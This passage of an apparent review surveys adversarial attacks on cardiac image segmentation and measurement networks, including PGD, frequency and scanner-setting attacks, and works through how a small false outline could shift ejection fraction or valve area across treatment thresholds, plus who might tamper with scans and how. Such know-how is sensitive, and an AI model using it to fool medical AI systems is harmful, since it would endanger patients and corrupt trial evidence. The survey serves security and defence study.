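A less alarming reading of that result is that the attack probably works largely by degrading the image in ways that would trouble any network. The U-Net lost 0.36 when the attack used its own weights and between 0.31 and 0.34 when the attack used another network's, so knowing the weights hardly helped. But SegResNet lost 0.35 with its own weights and only 0.14 to 0.19 with another's, so general image degradation can't fully explain the attack. Most of the damage came from changes to the image's low frequencies, which are its broad variations in brightness. Malik and colleagues also compared the altered scans with the originals using LPIPS, a measure of how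 alike two images look. Every attack made the heart scans look markedly less like the originals, and the frequency attack did so more than PGD.

The only non-adversarial corruption in the benchmark is Gaussian noise, so the benchmark can't show how much of the transfer is due to adversarial design rather than compression itself. A useful control would have been the same amount of compression, not targeted at any network.

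The benchmark also includes SAM-Med3D, a much larger model trained on many kinds of scan. Transferred attacks generally hurt it less than they hurt the six smaller networks, and again only the frequency attack had much effect.

### Heart ultrasound

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Budathoki and Dhakal, 2025) comes closest to an attack on an echocardiogram. The paper is easy to miss because it describes its heart images as "radiographic", but they are ultrasound images from CAMUS, a public set of apical two- and four-chamber views.

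They attacked CLIPSeg, a vision-language segmentation model that takes an image and a text prompt naming what to outline. CLIPSeg was built to outline everyday objects such as dogs and cups, so they first adapted it to medical images by training small extra layers inside it. Then, with full access to the model, they altered the images but not the prompts.

Without an attack, the Dice score on the heart images was 0.90. With a budget of 0.01, FGSM lowered it to 0.76 and 40 steps of PGD to 0.47. With a budget of 0.1, the same attacks lowered it to 0.71 and 0.15. Budathoki and Dhakal don't give the intensity scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, the larger budget is about 25 grey levels out of 255, which would be much easier to see than the smaller one.

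They ran the same attacks on images of bowel polyps and photographs of skin lesions. PGD with a budget of 0.01 lowered the scores only from 0.89 to 0.71 for polyps and from 0.92 to 0.89 for skin lesions. They suggest that greyscale images are more fragile because an attacker would have to disrupt all three channels of a colour image at once. This explanation is unconvincing because PGD changes every channel in the same step and, by their own description, the model receives three channels for every image.

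A more likely explanation is that PGD ran badly on the colour images. It should do at least about as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, but it did less on the skin lesions at all four budgets tested. Raising its budget from 0.01 to 0.03 also reduced the damage on both colour sets. So the experiment doesn't establish that heart ultrasound is unusually fragile. The fall from 0.90 to 0.47 is still valid, because a better-run attack could only have lowered the score further.

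Budathoki and Dhakal also looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would disrupt the labels on any scan, and failed to find one. Such a pattern would save an attacker from computing a new change for each patient. They give no details of the search, so their failure is only weak evidence that none exists. They tested one model, had access to its weights throughout, and did not choose a false outline for it to produce.

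### Measurements without labels, and the software that checks outlines

In *Steerable Pyramid Transform Enables Robust Left Ventricle Quantification*, Zhu, Ma and Xue (2022) attacked networks that estimate measurements directly from images, without first outlining the heart. They used MRI scans of 145 patients, with 20 images from each patient's heartbeat. The networks estimated 11 quantities: the areas of the left ventricle's cavity and muscle, three widths of the cavity and six wall thicknesses.

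Zhu and colleagues mainly tested a more robust design, which splits each image by scale and direction, discards the finest detail, and carries information from one image in the heartbeat to the next. They found it reasonably resistant to 50 steps of PGD but less resistant to 100. The versions that read each image on its own were all vulnerable.

That is only weak evidence that moving images hinder an attacker, because if 100 steps do more damage than 50, the 50-step attack hadn't reached its full effect and surviving it proves little.

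The experiment also can't show how small a change is enough. Zhu and colleagues left out the part of PGD that caps the total change. With their smallest step, 1/255, a pixel could change by up to 50/255 over 50 steps, about a fifth of the full range. Their largest step, 48/255, could turn black into white in six steps. They describe the altered images as generally imperceptible, which is hard to accept for the larger steps.

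An attacker might also want to fool the software that checks the labels. One kind of checker predicts the Dice score from a scan and its finished outline, without a human tracing for comparison. In *Robust Image Segmentation Quality Assessment*, Zhou, Deng and Wu (2019) attacked two such checkers on ACDC outlines of the left ventricle's muscle. Their one-step attack altered the image data but not the outline.

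The average error of an existing checker rose from 0.04 to 0.08 with a budget of 0.05, and to 0.16 with a budget of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues' own checker removes the outlined muscle from the scan, has a network fill the gap, and compares the result with the original. Its error rose from 0.04 to 0.12 at the largest budget. With an error of 0.16, an outline with a true score of 0.70 could get a grade of 0.86 or, equally, 0.54, because the attack only aimed to make the grade wrong. A budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be obvious to anyone looking at the scan.

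A real attacker would need a single altered scan that made the labelling network draw a false outline and the checker approve it. Nobody seems to have tried this on the heart. There is no obvious reason it should be impossible, since a many-step attack can pursue both goals at once by adding their losses, but each added goal leaves fewer alterations that would work.

### Changing the scanner's settings

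All the attacks described so far alter a finished image. Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) instead altered how the scanner forms the image, in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*. They studied the liver, but their method uses features that heart ultrasound shares.

An ultrasound scanner turns echoes into a picture. It brightens the deeper echoes, because tissue has absorbed some of their sound, and compresses a very wide range of echo strengths into 256 grey levels. Byra and colleagues kept the patients' echoes unchanged and altered three settings: how much the deeper echoes were brightened, and the lower and upper cut-offs for the echo strengths shown.

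The attack did not use the network's weights. At each step, it tested each of the three settings slightly higher and slightly lower, which took six tries, then moved all three a small amount in the directions that made the network's output worse. With the step sizes and limits that Byra and colleagues chose, the settings reach their limits after about ten steps, so an attack needs about 60 tries per patient.

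The network correctly classified 27 of 33 patients as having or not having a fatty liver, and the attack changed the answer for 13 of those 27, or 48%. In one successful case, the attack raised the depth correction from 0.9 to 1.05 decibels per centimetre per megahertz and the lower cut-off from 10 to 11.5 decibels, and reduced the upper cut-off from 55 to 54.5 decibels. These adjustments are small, and Byra and colleagues point out that someone changing the scanner's settings for ordinary reasons could cause a similar change by accident.

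The experiment was small, and the network was mediocre given that about 65% of the patients had the disease and calling everyone ill would have been right that often. The training data also included images from these same echoes, always made with the original settings, so the network could not learn that the settings on that scanner can vary. Byra and colleagues expect that training on images made with varied settings would help.

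The same mechanism applies to the heart, because cardiac scanners also correct for depth and compress the echoes, and the labelling network usually sees only the finished picture. But the attack would probably succeed less often. A fatty liver shows up in the brightness and texture of the tissue, which these settings change. A view label depends more on how the chambers are arranged, and an outline of the ventricle depends on the border between dark blood and brighter muscle. Both should survive a moderate change in brightness. Faint structures may be an exception, because raising the lower cut-off can erase a weak echo from a thin valve leaflet or a poorly seen stretch of wall.

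An attacker who can adjust only three settings also has far less control than one who can change 50,000 pixels. They might be able to change a borderline label, but they could not make the network produce an outline of their choice.

### What nobody seems to have tested

There appears to be no published attack on an echocardiographic view classifier. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views* comes closest, but it tests a classifier on simulated image faults that were not designed to fool it. There also appear to be no published attacks on networks that estimate EF from video, software that outlines the valves, or software that measures the aortic valve on CT before valve replacement. These findings are provisional, especially for valves and CT, because a paper about something else could include such a test, as happened with the CAMUS results.

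The lack of a published attack is not evidence that these networks are safe. Networks that label heart views have the same components as the networks that failed, and are trained in the same way. Networks that read electrocardiograms have failed too. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports an attack that changed the diagnosis for 74% of correctly classified recordings. A basic white-box test on a view classifier with public weights would take little more than a graphics card and some spare time, and no one has reported trying one and failing. A view classifier with no special training would very probably fail against PGD.

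To raise a patient's EF by 15 points, an attacker would have to enlarge the labelled ventricle in some frames and shrink it in others, with smooth changes between frames, and do so in two views if the software uses the standard method. Nobody has shown this, even with access to the network's weights. It also seems that nobody has followed one altered heart scan through a complete system, from the view label to the report, or attacked a commercial product.

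| Structure or label | Imaging method | Attacker's knowledge | Source | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heart | Chest X-ray | Weights known | Bortsova and colleagues | 97.8% overlap with a heart symbol | Chambers not visible; 20 test images |
| Whole heart | Chest X-ray | Substitute network | Bortsova and colleagues | Redrawing failed | Methods designed to transfer |
| Ventricles and heart muscle | MRI | Weights known | Malik and colleagues | Dice fell to 0.20–0.25 under PGD | Chosen shapes; scores for each structure |
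| Ventricles and heart muscle | MRI | Substitute network | Malik and colleagues | Average Dice loss of 0.02–0.06 (PGD) or 0.23–0.28 (frequency attack) | Comparison with ordinary compression |
| Left ventricle measurements | MRI | Weights known | Zhu and colleagues | Single-image networks all vulnerable | Attacks with a capped total change |
| Quality grade for muscle outlines | MRI | Weights known | Zhou and colleagues | Grading error rose from 0.04 to 0.16 | Fooling labeller and checker together |
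| Heart structures in apical views | Ultrasound | Weights known | Budathoki and Dhakal | Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.47 | Other models; transfer; chosen shapes |
| Fatty liver (not a heart label) | Ultrasound | Output scores only | Byra and colleagues | 13 of 27 answers changed | The same attack on heart images |
| Heart view | Ultrasound | None tested | None found | None | Any attack at all |
| EF from video | Ultrasound | None tested | None found | None | Any attack at all |
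| Valves | Ultrasound, CT | None tested | None found | None | Any attack at all |

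## What would a wrong label do to the diagnosis and the treatment?

Misplacing a heart structure's border by a millimetre or two can change which treatments a patient qualifies for if their measurement is near a cut-off. Nobody seems to have traced an altered heart scan through to a treatment decision, so the evidence comes from arithmetic and from studies of errors that occurred without an attack. The patients in the worked examples are invented, and their measurements are calculated.

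### A ventricle outlined slightly too small

EF compares the volume of the left ventricle when it is full (EDV) with the volume left after it contracts (ESV):

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

Suppose a patient's EDV is 120 mL and ESV is 72 mL. The ventricle has pumped out 48 mL of its 120 mL, so the EF is 40%. If the software outlines the full ventricle correctly but draws the contracted ventricle 10% too small in every dimension, the calculated ESV is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, times the true one, which is about 52 mL. The EF then comes out at 56%.

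In a weaker heart, a smaller error is enough. With an EDV of 150 mL and an ESV of 105 mL, the EF is 30%. If the end-systolic outline is 5% too small in every dimension, the measured ESV falls to 90 mL and the measured EF rises to 40%. An egg-shaped ventricle of 105 mL, twice as long as it is wide, is about 4.6 cm across, so the error moves the border on each side inwards by just over a millimetre.

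Shrinking the second outline to a fraction s of its true size raises EF by (1 − EF) × (1 − s³), so the error is larger for weaker hearts. A 5% shrink adds 10 points to an EF of 30% but less than 6 points to an EF of 60%.

Some errors cancel out. If both outlines are 5% too small, both volumes fall by the same proportion and the EF stays at 30%.

The standard ultrasound method also gives some protection. It treats the ventricle as a stack of oval discs, taking one width of each disc from the four-chamber view and the other from the two-chamber view. If only one view has the false outline, and the length comes from the other view, the measured ESV falls by 5% instead of 14%, and the measured EF is 33.5% instead of 40%. Software that measures from a single view lacks this protection.

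### Which cut-offs would the error cross?

Doctors sort heart failure into types by EF. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology (2026) abolished the middle type, which had covered EFs of 41% to 49%, so Europe now has only "reduced" (below 50%) and "preserved" (50% or above). The United States still uses the middle type, which the Heart Failure Society of America defended in May (Kohli, 2026, *Practical Guidance for Managing HF with Mildly Reduced Ejection Fraction*). The next American guideline is due in late 2027. If a patient's EF of 40% is misread as 56%, the diagnosis changes from reduced to preserved under either scheme.

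The new European guideline also ties several drugs to EF. For people whose hearts show damage but who have no symptoms yet, it newly recommends an ACE inhibitor if EF is 40% or below and a beta-blocker if EF is below 50%, in both cases to reduce the risk of death and of hospital admission for heart failure (Guideline Central, 2026). The same patient would therefore qualify for both drugs with a measured EF of 40%, but for neither on these grounds with a measured EF of 56%.

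The patient whose EF of 30% is misread as 40% is still classed as having heart failure with reduced EF under either scheme, but might not be offered a defibrillator. This implant monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes life-threatening. According to the European Society of Cardiology's (2026) report on the CMR GUIDE trial, doctors recommend the implant for certain heart failure patients whose EF is 35% or less despite optimised medication. Patients with a higher EF aren't eligible for a preventive implant.

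Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, applies similar limits. Under CMS's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators (ICDs)*, it covers a defibrillator at an EF of 35% or below for patients with a severely weakened, enlarged heart and mild to moderate symptoms. After a heart attack, the limit is 30%, and patients do not need to have symptoms of heart failure.

| EF | What it decides | Worked example that crosses it | Source |
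|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or below | Medicare cover for a defibrillator after a heart attack | 30% read as 40% | CMS |
| 35% or below | A defibrillator for certain patients with heart failure | 30% read as 40% | European Society of Cardiology; CMS |
| 40% or below | An ACE inhibitor for people without symptoms | 40% read as 56% | Guideline Central |
| 45% or above | Semaglutide or tirzepatide, for obese patients with symptoms | 40% read as 56% | Guideline Central |
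| Below 50% | "Reduced" type in Europe; a beta-blocker for people without symptoms | 40% read as 56% | European Society of Cardiology; Guideline Central |

Figures collected in *Cardiac rhythm devices in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Bozkurt, Mullens and colleagues, 2025) give a rough idea of the harm from wrongly refusing patients a defibrillator. In one large drug trial, about 3.5% of the patients who were eligible for a defibrillator but didn't have one died suddenly each year. In another trial, defibrillators halved the risk of sudden death. Together these figures suggest one or two extra sudden deaths a year for every 100 patients wrongly refused a device. The effect on deaths from all causes is less certain. Pooled trials showed a 24% reduction, but the trial in which defibrillators halved sudden deaths showed no reduction in deaths overall.

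An error in the other direction could lead to an operation. If the true EF is 40%, with an EDV of 150 mL, drawing the second outline 5% too large lowers the measured EF to about 31%. CMR GUIDE tested defibrillators in 353 patients with scarred hearts and EFs of 36% to 50%. Sudden death or a dangerous rhythm occurred in 7.8% of patients with a defibrillator and 9.2% of those with only a monitor, but the difference was not significant. Sudden death was less common with the defibrillator, at 1.7% against 5.8%. A patient who got a defibrillator because of a falsely low EF would therefore have surgery for an uncertain benefit.

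### A valve opening that looks too wide

To grade aortic stenosis, software usually calculates the size of the valve's opening from blood flow, using the continuity equation. All the blood that passes through the outflow tract, the channel just below the valve, must also pass through the valve, so:

valve area = π × (d / 2)² × VTI(outflow) / VTI(valve)

Here d is the diameter of the outflow tract, measured on the image. Each VTI (velocity-time integral), measured by Doppler, is the distance that blood travels at that point during one beat. With a diameter of 2.0 cm and VTIs of 20 and 80 cm, the calculated valve area is 0.79 cm². If a wrong label increases the measured diameter to 2.3 cm, the calculated area rises to 1.04 cm².

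*Valvulo-Arterial Impedance and Dimensionless Index for Risk Stratifying Patients* defines severe stenosis as a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less, and *Aortic Valve Interventions in Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, from January 2026, uses the same threshold. The false diameter raises the calculated area above this threshold, so a severe stenosis is classified as moderate. Because the equation squares the diameter, overestimating the diameter by 15% overestimates the area by 32%.

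A false EF could also affect the decision to replace a valve. According to *A Contemporary Approach to the Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, American and European guidelines both give valve replacement their strongest recommendation for patients with severe stenosis who have symptoms or an EF below 50%. A patient with severe stenosis, no symptoms and a true EF of 40% would lose that recommendation if the software reported 56%. *Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that the European guideline also includes a weaker recommendation for an otherwise unexplained fall in EF to below 55%, but a reported EF of 56% would not meet that threshold either.

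An error of 15% is larger than the ordinary variation in measuring the diameter, which *Echocardiographic Evaluation of Aortic Stenosis* puts at 5% to 8%. An 8% overestimate would give this patient an area of 0.92 cm², which is still severe. An overestimate of about 13% would move the area out of the severe range. *Diagnosis and Management of Aortic Valve Stenosis* advises measuring the diameter at least five times, which averages out random errors but would not help if an attacker had altered every frame in the same way.

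One well-known natural error is nearly as large as the one in the example. The equation assumes that the outflow tract is round, but it is usually oval, and the standard view shows its shorter diameter. *Impact of left ventricular outflow tract ellipticity* (Maes et al., 2017) argues that this assumption is probably the main reason why ultrasound underestimates the valve area. According to a summary of its results for 190 patients in *Journal of Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance 2017*, using the oval shape raised the valve area by 29%, and 43% of the patients with severe stenosis but a low pressure gradient became moderate cases. A cardiologist who knows this would not find an area of 1.04 cm² suspicious.

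Doctors also grade stenosis by how fast blood flows through the valve and by the pressure gradient, the drop in pressure across it. Both come from Doppler and don't depend on the diameter. If the mean gradient is 40 mmHg or more, the stenosis still looks severe, whatever the outline shows. *Categories of Aortic Stenosis* describes a recognised type in which the gradient is high but the valve area doesn't match it.

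The danger is greater when the gradient is low. The correct area then indicates severe stenosis, but the gradient does not. *Discordant moderate aortic stenosis*, which discusses such disagreement in up to one patient in five, calls it crucial to recheck the images for measurement errors. The false diameter would make both measurements indicate moderate stenosis, so the cardiologist would lose the warning to recheck the images.

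One check would still work because it doesn't use the diameter. *Unraveling the Enigma of Moderate Aortic Stenosis* recommends dividing the outflow velocity integral by the valve's. A ratio below 0.25 means severe stenosis, and one from 0.25 to 0.5 means moderate. In the example the ratio is 20/80, or exactly 0.25, so a careful reader could at least see that the case was borderline.

Dividing the area by the patient's body surface area can also help, because it gives another threshold for severe stenosis, 0.6 cm² per square metre. For a patient with a surface area of 1.9 m², the false area of 1.04 cm² gives 0.55, which is still severe. For a patient with a surface area of 1.7 m², it gives 0.61, which is just above the threshold.

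### The right outline in the wrong view

Each apical view cuts through different walls of the left ventricle, so the views aren't interchangeable. The four-chamber view shows the wall between the ventricles and the wall opposite it, while the two-chamber view shows the front and lower walls. A heart attack often damages only one region, so a ventricle can contract well in one view and poorly in the other.

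Suppose a ventricle is 5.0 cm wide in both views when full and, for simplicity, that its length doesn't change. After contraction it measures 3.6 cm in the four-chamber view but 4.6 cm in the two-chamber view, because one wall there barely moves. The EF is 1 − (3.6 × 4.6) / (5.0 × 5.0), or 34%. If the software labels a second four-chamber clip as the two-chamber view, it uses 3.6 cm twice and reports 48%. Even though every outline is correct, the wrong label moves the patient from below the 35% threshold for a defibrillator to above it.

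Networks that estimate EF directly from video are also sensitive to the view. Duffy, Christensen and Ouyang (2023), in *Leveraging 3D Echocardiograms to Evaluate AI Model Performance in Predicting Cardiac Function*, tested this on EchoNet-Dynamic. They cut flat slices through more than 1,300 three-dimensional ultrasound recordings at different angles and positions. The slices simulated what the model would have received if the sonographer had turned, slid or tilted the probe while the patient's heart stayed the same.

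On the slices that most resembled a proper four-chamber view, the model's EF estimate was off by 7.3 points on average. Rotating the slice raised the average error to 10.9 points, and shifting it sideways raised the error to 14.7. Even the best slices gave worse results than ordinary ultrasound clips do, probably in part because three-dimensional recordings are less sharp, so the increases in error are more informative than the absolute values.

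The direction of the errors matters more for treatment. On poor views, the model tended to give an EF somewhat below its training-data average of about 55%. For a patient near that average, this looks like a modest underestimate. But for patients with a true EF below 30%, the estimates tended to be too high, so a poor view makes the patients most likely to need a defibrillator look healthier than they are.

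When the probe's angle cuts off the tip of the ventricle, people tend to overestimate EF, but the model tended to underestimate it. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't calculate EF from the ventricle's volume as a sonographer would. A sonographer may therefore misjudge which way a bad image skews the model's result.

None of these errors came from an attack. But if the software chooses clips by their view label, an attacker who changed the label could send the model a clip from the wrong plane without anyone moving the probe. The model would probably still produce a believable EF.

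Wrong view labels in the training data seem to do much less damage, at least when there are few of them. In *Clinically Feasible and Accurate View Classification of Echocardiographic Images Using Deep Learning*, Kusunose, Haga and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate EF, using training data with different shares of mislabelled views. Its estimates correlated with the reference EFs at 0.82 with no wrong labels, 0.82 with 0.5%, 0.78 with 1.5% and 0.80 with 1.9%. The differences were not statistically significant.

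This result is reassuring about occasional accidents in a training set, but it has little bearing on an attack. A few bad images matter little among thousands of good ones, but a patient whose own clip is mislabelled doesn't have thousands of other clips to offset the mistake. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error, so a network that read every EF ten points too high would score just as well. Someone poisoning the data could also choose which images to mislabel, and mislabel more than 1.9% of them.

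### Loud errors and quiet errors

Some wrong labels produce obviously implausible results. If the labelled ventricle is larger after contraction than before, the EF is negative. If the label spreads into the atrium and the lungs, the ventricle may appear to hold a litre of blood. These errors can delay a diagnosis because someone has to repeat the measurement, but they are unlikely to lead to the wrong treatment if anyone looks at the result.

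Swapping the labels of the two ventricles would make a coloured overlay look plainly wrong to a cardiologist, because the right ventricle has a different shape and sits on the other side of the dividing wall. But someone who saw only the ejection fraction (EF) might not notice the error. Both ventricles pump about the same amount of blood with each beat, so the right ventricle's EF can look like an ordinary left ventricular EF.

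The 5% shrink is easy to miss in both the outline and the measurements. The outline still follows the chamber, an ESV of 90 mL is normal for a weak heart, and an EF of 40% isn't surprising in a patient with heart failure. *Exploration of the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Heart Failure* reports that one doctor's readings of the same patient usually vary by 3% to 5%. The error is larger than that, but it would still be hard to tell from the ordinary disagreement between two kinds of scan.

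*Potential clinical impact of cardiovascular magnetic resonance assessment of ejection fraction* compared ejection fraction (EF) measured by ultrasound and by MRI in 52 patients whose doctors were considering a defibrillator. For most patients, the MRI result was between 16 points below the ultrasound result and 10 points above it. Using MRI instead of ultrasound changed eligibility for 11 patients at the 35% threshold. In *Assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction in patients eligible for ICD therapy*, the two scans led to opposite conclusions about eligibility for 28% of 152 patients. If an attacker made an ultrasound EF of 30% read as 40% and a later MRI showed 30%, the doctors would have no reason to suspect tampering. They would probably trust the MRI, which is more reproducible, so the patient would be safe, but many patients never have an MRI.

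An error can be even harder to notice at a follow-up scan. Doctors usually give a new heart failure patient drugs first, then measure EF again before deciding on a defibrillator. The 2021 European guidelines suggested considering one after three months of treatment. The drugs often improve EF, so if a patient's EF is still 30% at the second scan but the software reports 40%, the drugs appear to have worked. The doctor was hoping for that result and has little reason to question it.

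Whether clinicians would notice errors like these, and whether software could catch them automatically, are separate questions with their own evidence.

### Does treatment ever rest on one number?

Cardiologists could fairly object that they base treatment on more than the ejection fraction, including symptoms, blood tests, the ECG, earlier scans and the cause of the disease. In June 2026 several heart societies jointly published a new definition of heart failure that, according to Walsh, Køber and colleagues (2026), "moves away from rigid left ventricular ejection fraction cutoffs". In *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, Mills and Singh (2026) call the old thresholds arbitrary because they took too little account of sex, age, ethnicity and the type of scan. The new definition will underpin the next American guideline, according to the American College of Cardiology's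 *Updated Global Definition of HF Aims to Improve Prevention, Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026).

That definition has not yet replaced the cut-offs. The new European guideline, published two months after it, still divided heart failure at 50%. Lars Køber and Marianna Adamo, who chaired the group that wrote the guideline, had also co-written the definition.

For patients who already have symptoms, the objection is largely right. The European guideline now recommends one class of heart failure drug, the mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, regardless of EF. It also recommends continuing the main drugs when EF improves, so a false rise from 40% to 56% in someone already on treatment shouldn't end that treatment. The same error on a first scan would do more harm, because the patient might never start some of the drugs.

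This argument is less convincing for people without symptoms. They have no breathlessness to suggest that a reassuring EF is wrong, and the recommendations for an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker depend on EF. Other evidence, such as an abnormal ECG or a previous heart attack, might still make a doctor look again.

Defibrillator decisions depend most directly on EF, and the rules protect patients better against a falsely low EF than a falsely high one. For patients who have not yet had a dangerous heart rhythm, Medicare requires other steps besides a low EF before an implant, and each gives someone a chance to notice the mistake. The doctor and patient must formally discuss the decision, and there are waiting periods after a recent heart attack or heart surgery. Patients whose heart disease isn't caused by blocked arteries must also have at least three months of drug treatment.

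A falsely high EF can end the process, because Medicare's rule lists no second scan for patients who miss the cut-off. A patient with an EF of 40% doesn't qualify even if they meet every other condition. The rule sets no EF limit for people who have survived certain cardiac arrests or dangerous rhythms, or for people with some inherited conditions. Doctors can also weigh scarring and genetic results, but Bozkurt and colleagues advise following the current guidelines while research on such methods continues. For patients outside those exceptions, a wrong label that raises EF is therefore more dangerous than one that lowers it.

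Even then, the patient might not have received a defibrillator. Of 25,296 American patients who qualified for one as a precaution between 2012 and 2020, only 2,118, or about one in twelve, had one implanted within a year.

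## Who could alter a scan, and why would they?

Hospital staff, equipment vendors and outsiders who break into a hospital's network could alter a heart scan, but most would have an easier way to get what they wanted. An adversarial scan makes most sense for someone who controls the image but not the person or software that reads it, such as a company running a drug trial. There appears to be no confirmed attack of this kind on a working clinical system.

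### From the scanner to the report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a laboratory version of an imaging network to study its weaknesses. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, NIST's December 2020 guide, describes the route an image takes through a hospital. A technologist takes the images, checks them, sometimes annotates them and sends them to the archive. A specialist then opens them at a workstation, interprets them and adds notes for the report. IT staff and equipment managers also have access along the way, as do some people outside the hospital, such as vendors who maintain the archive remotely and specialists who read scans from elsewhere.

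| Where the change happens | Access it takes | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Operating or servicing the machine | The altered scan |
| Between scanner and archive | Control of part of the hospital network | The altered scan |
| Archive | An account that can replace stored images | The altered scan |
| Copy sent to the analysis software | Control of that connection, or of the server that runs the software | The original scan with a wrong result |
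| Report | An account that can edit reports | The original scan with false text |

An attacker who changes the scan before it reaches the archive may leave the hospital without a clean copy, but the change has to be subtle because the doctor will also see the altered image. If the attacker changes only the copy sent to the analysis software, the doctor sees the original, so the change doesn't have to be subtle. But the hospital could then expose the error by rerunning the software on the archived scan.

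Altering a scan requires access that most people don't have. *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI*, a June 2023 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considers a hypothetical radiology practice that sends X-rays to a cloud server to be checked for osteoporosis. It concludes that only someone who has already compromised part of the system, such as the scanner or its software, could carry out an adversarial attack.

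NIST rated the threats to its laboratory network assuming no protective measures were in place. It rated the likelihood of an insider abusing their access as "high", the likelihood of someone altering stored data as "moderate", and the risk of a misdiagnosis from altered images as "high". These are judgements about a laboratory, not counts of incidents, and NIST tells hospitals to make their own assessments. Staff also routinely reject poor images, correct scans filed under the wrong entry and delete old ones, so changes to an archive don't prove tampering.

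Some changes don't require access to any file. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* suggests that an eye doctor could stick a specially designed pattern on the camera lens, so that every photograph would already contain the attack. In ultrasound, the person holding the probe controls its angle and the scanner's settings, and Byra and colleagues' liver experiment showed that small changes to the settings can be enough for an attack.

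### What would a false heart label be worth?

The usual argument for taking the threat seriously is financial. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, March 2019) that American insurers process billions of claims a year and that medical fraud was already a $250 billion industry. Some doctors bill for a more expensive service than they provided, and some exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted.

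Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that runs a photograph of a mole through a cancer classifier before paying for its removal. A dishonest dermatologist could alter the photograph so that the classifier calls a harmless mole malignant. The motive is realistic. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* cites a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine an insurer altering mildly abnormal retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it would have to pay for.

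Payment for heart treatment may depend on a measurement, as with Medicare's 35% EF limit for preventive defibrillators. If the software draws the contracted ventricle slightly too large, it lowers the measured EF, which would benefit a hospital that wanted to implant more defibrillators. Drawing it slightly too small would benefit an insurer that wanted to pay for fewer. A wrong anatomical label would serve either of them better than a wrong disease label, because payment depends on the measurement. But the hospital would have reason to alter the scan only if the insurer recalculates EF from it, since a dishonest doctor could otherwise just write a false EF in the report.

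Drug and device trials are a better fit. Finlayson and colleagues note that regulators have shown interest in using software measurements to judge whether a treatment works, and that a company could then alter the scans taken after treatment. The rewards are large. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* cites an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval. The paper's example is a trial that measures tumours, but a heart trial might measure the change in ejection fraction.

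In one patient, a false 3-point rise in EF is lost among ordinary measurement errors. Over a whole trial, a deliberate shift remains after those errors have largely averaged out. Suppose 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo, and the measured changes in EF have a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance would typically separate the two groups' averages by about 0.8 points. Adding 3 points to the measured change of every patient on the drug would create a difference nearly four times as large, which would look like strong evidence that the drug works.

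To bias the result, the company would have to know which patients got the drug, and blinding exists to prevent that. If it added 3 points to every patient's measurement, the shift would cancel out when the groups were compared. A trial without a comparison group lacks this protection.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, add extortion as a motive. An attacker could tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand payment to restore them. The threat works by making doctors doubt every image, so it hardly matters whether the attacker changed a heart label or a disease label, and a convincing false claim of tampering might also work.

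Levy and colleagues also mention revenge, fame and terrorism as motives. A false heart label would be an unreliable way to harm one person, because few patients wrongly refused a defibrillator would die for lack of it in any one year. Hiding a tumour from detection software would probably be more dangerous. False heart labels would be a more serious threat if the aim were to harm a hospital's patients in general, because a small added risk matters more when it falls on thousands of people.

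Some people might alter a scan with good intentions. Finlayson and colleagues describe a doctor who types phrases into a patient's record, chosen so that an insurer's software will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs. Similarly, a doctor might be sure that a patient with an EF of 37% needs a defibrillator. Drawing the contracted ventricle about 1% too large in every dimension would lower the EF to 35%. But repeat readings often differ by more than two points, so the doctor could instead measure again and keep the lower result.

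ENISA also considers a radiologist who deliberately mislabels the training images without touching a patient's scan. Its suggested motives are prejudice, money from a rival practice and fear of losing work to the software. This could be a serious problem for a network that names heart views, since a single person may do all the labelling, as in Naidoo and colleagues' project.

### What does the attacker have to know about the model?

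The easiest attacks use the network's weights. Several research models have public weights, and Levy and colleagues warn that an attacker might buy a commercial product and extract the network from it. Without the weights, an attacker may have to rely on a transfer attack.

In early tests reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacks computed on a substitute network cut the real network's accuracy from 91% to 0.01% on retinal photographs, from 95% to 15% on chest X-rays and from 88% to 38% on photographs of skin. The two networks' similarities may have made these attacks easier. They had the same design, and both had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. This use of earlier training, called pretraining, is common in medical imaging because it saves time and often improves accuracy.

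Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured how much such similarities matter in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. (Gerda Bortsova also led the heart-symbol study.) They trained two standard network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and cancer in lymph node tissue. They split each training set into two halves with no patients in common, so they could train the real network on one half and the substitute on either the same half or the other.

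The attacker could not see the real network's weights or try images on it, and wanted to cause any error rather than a particular one. No pixel changed by more than 1% of the intensity range. The table gives the real network's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD, when neither network was pretrained. An AUC of 1 means the network ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means it gets the order wrong more often than right.

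| Substitute network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
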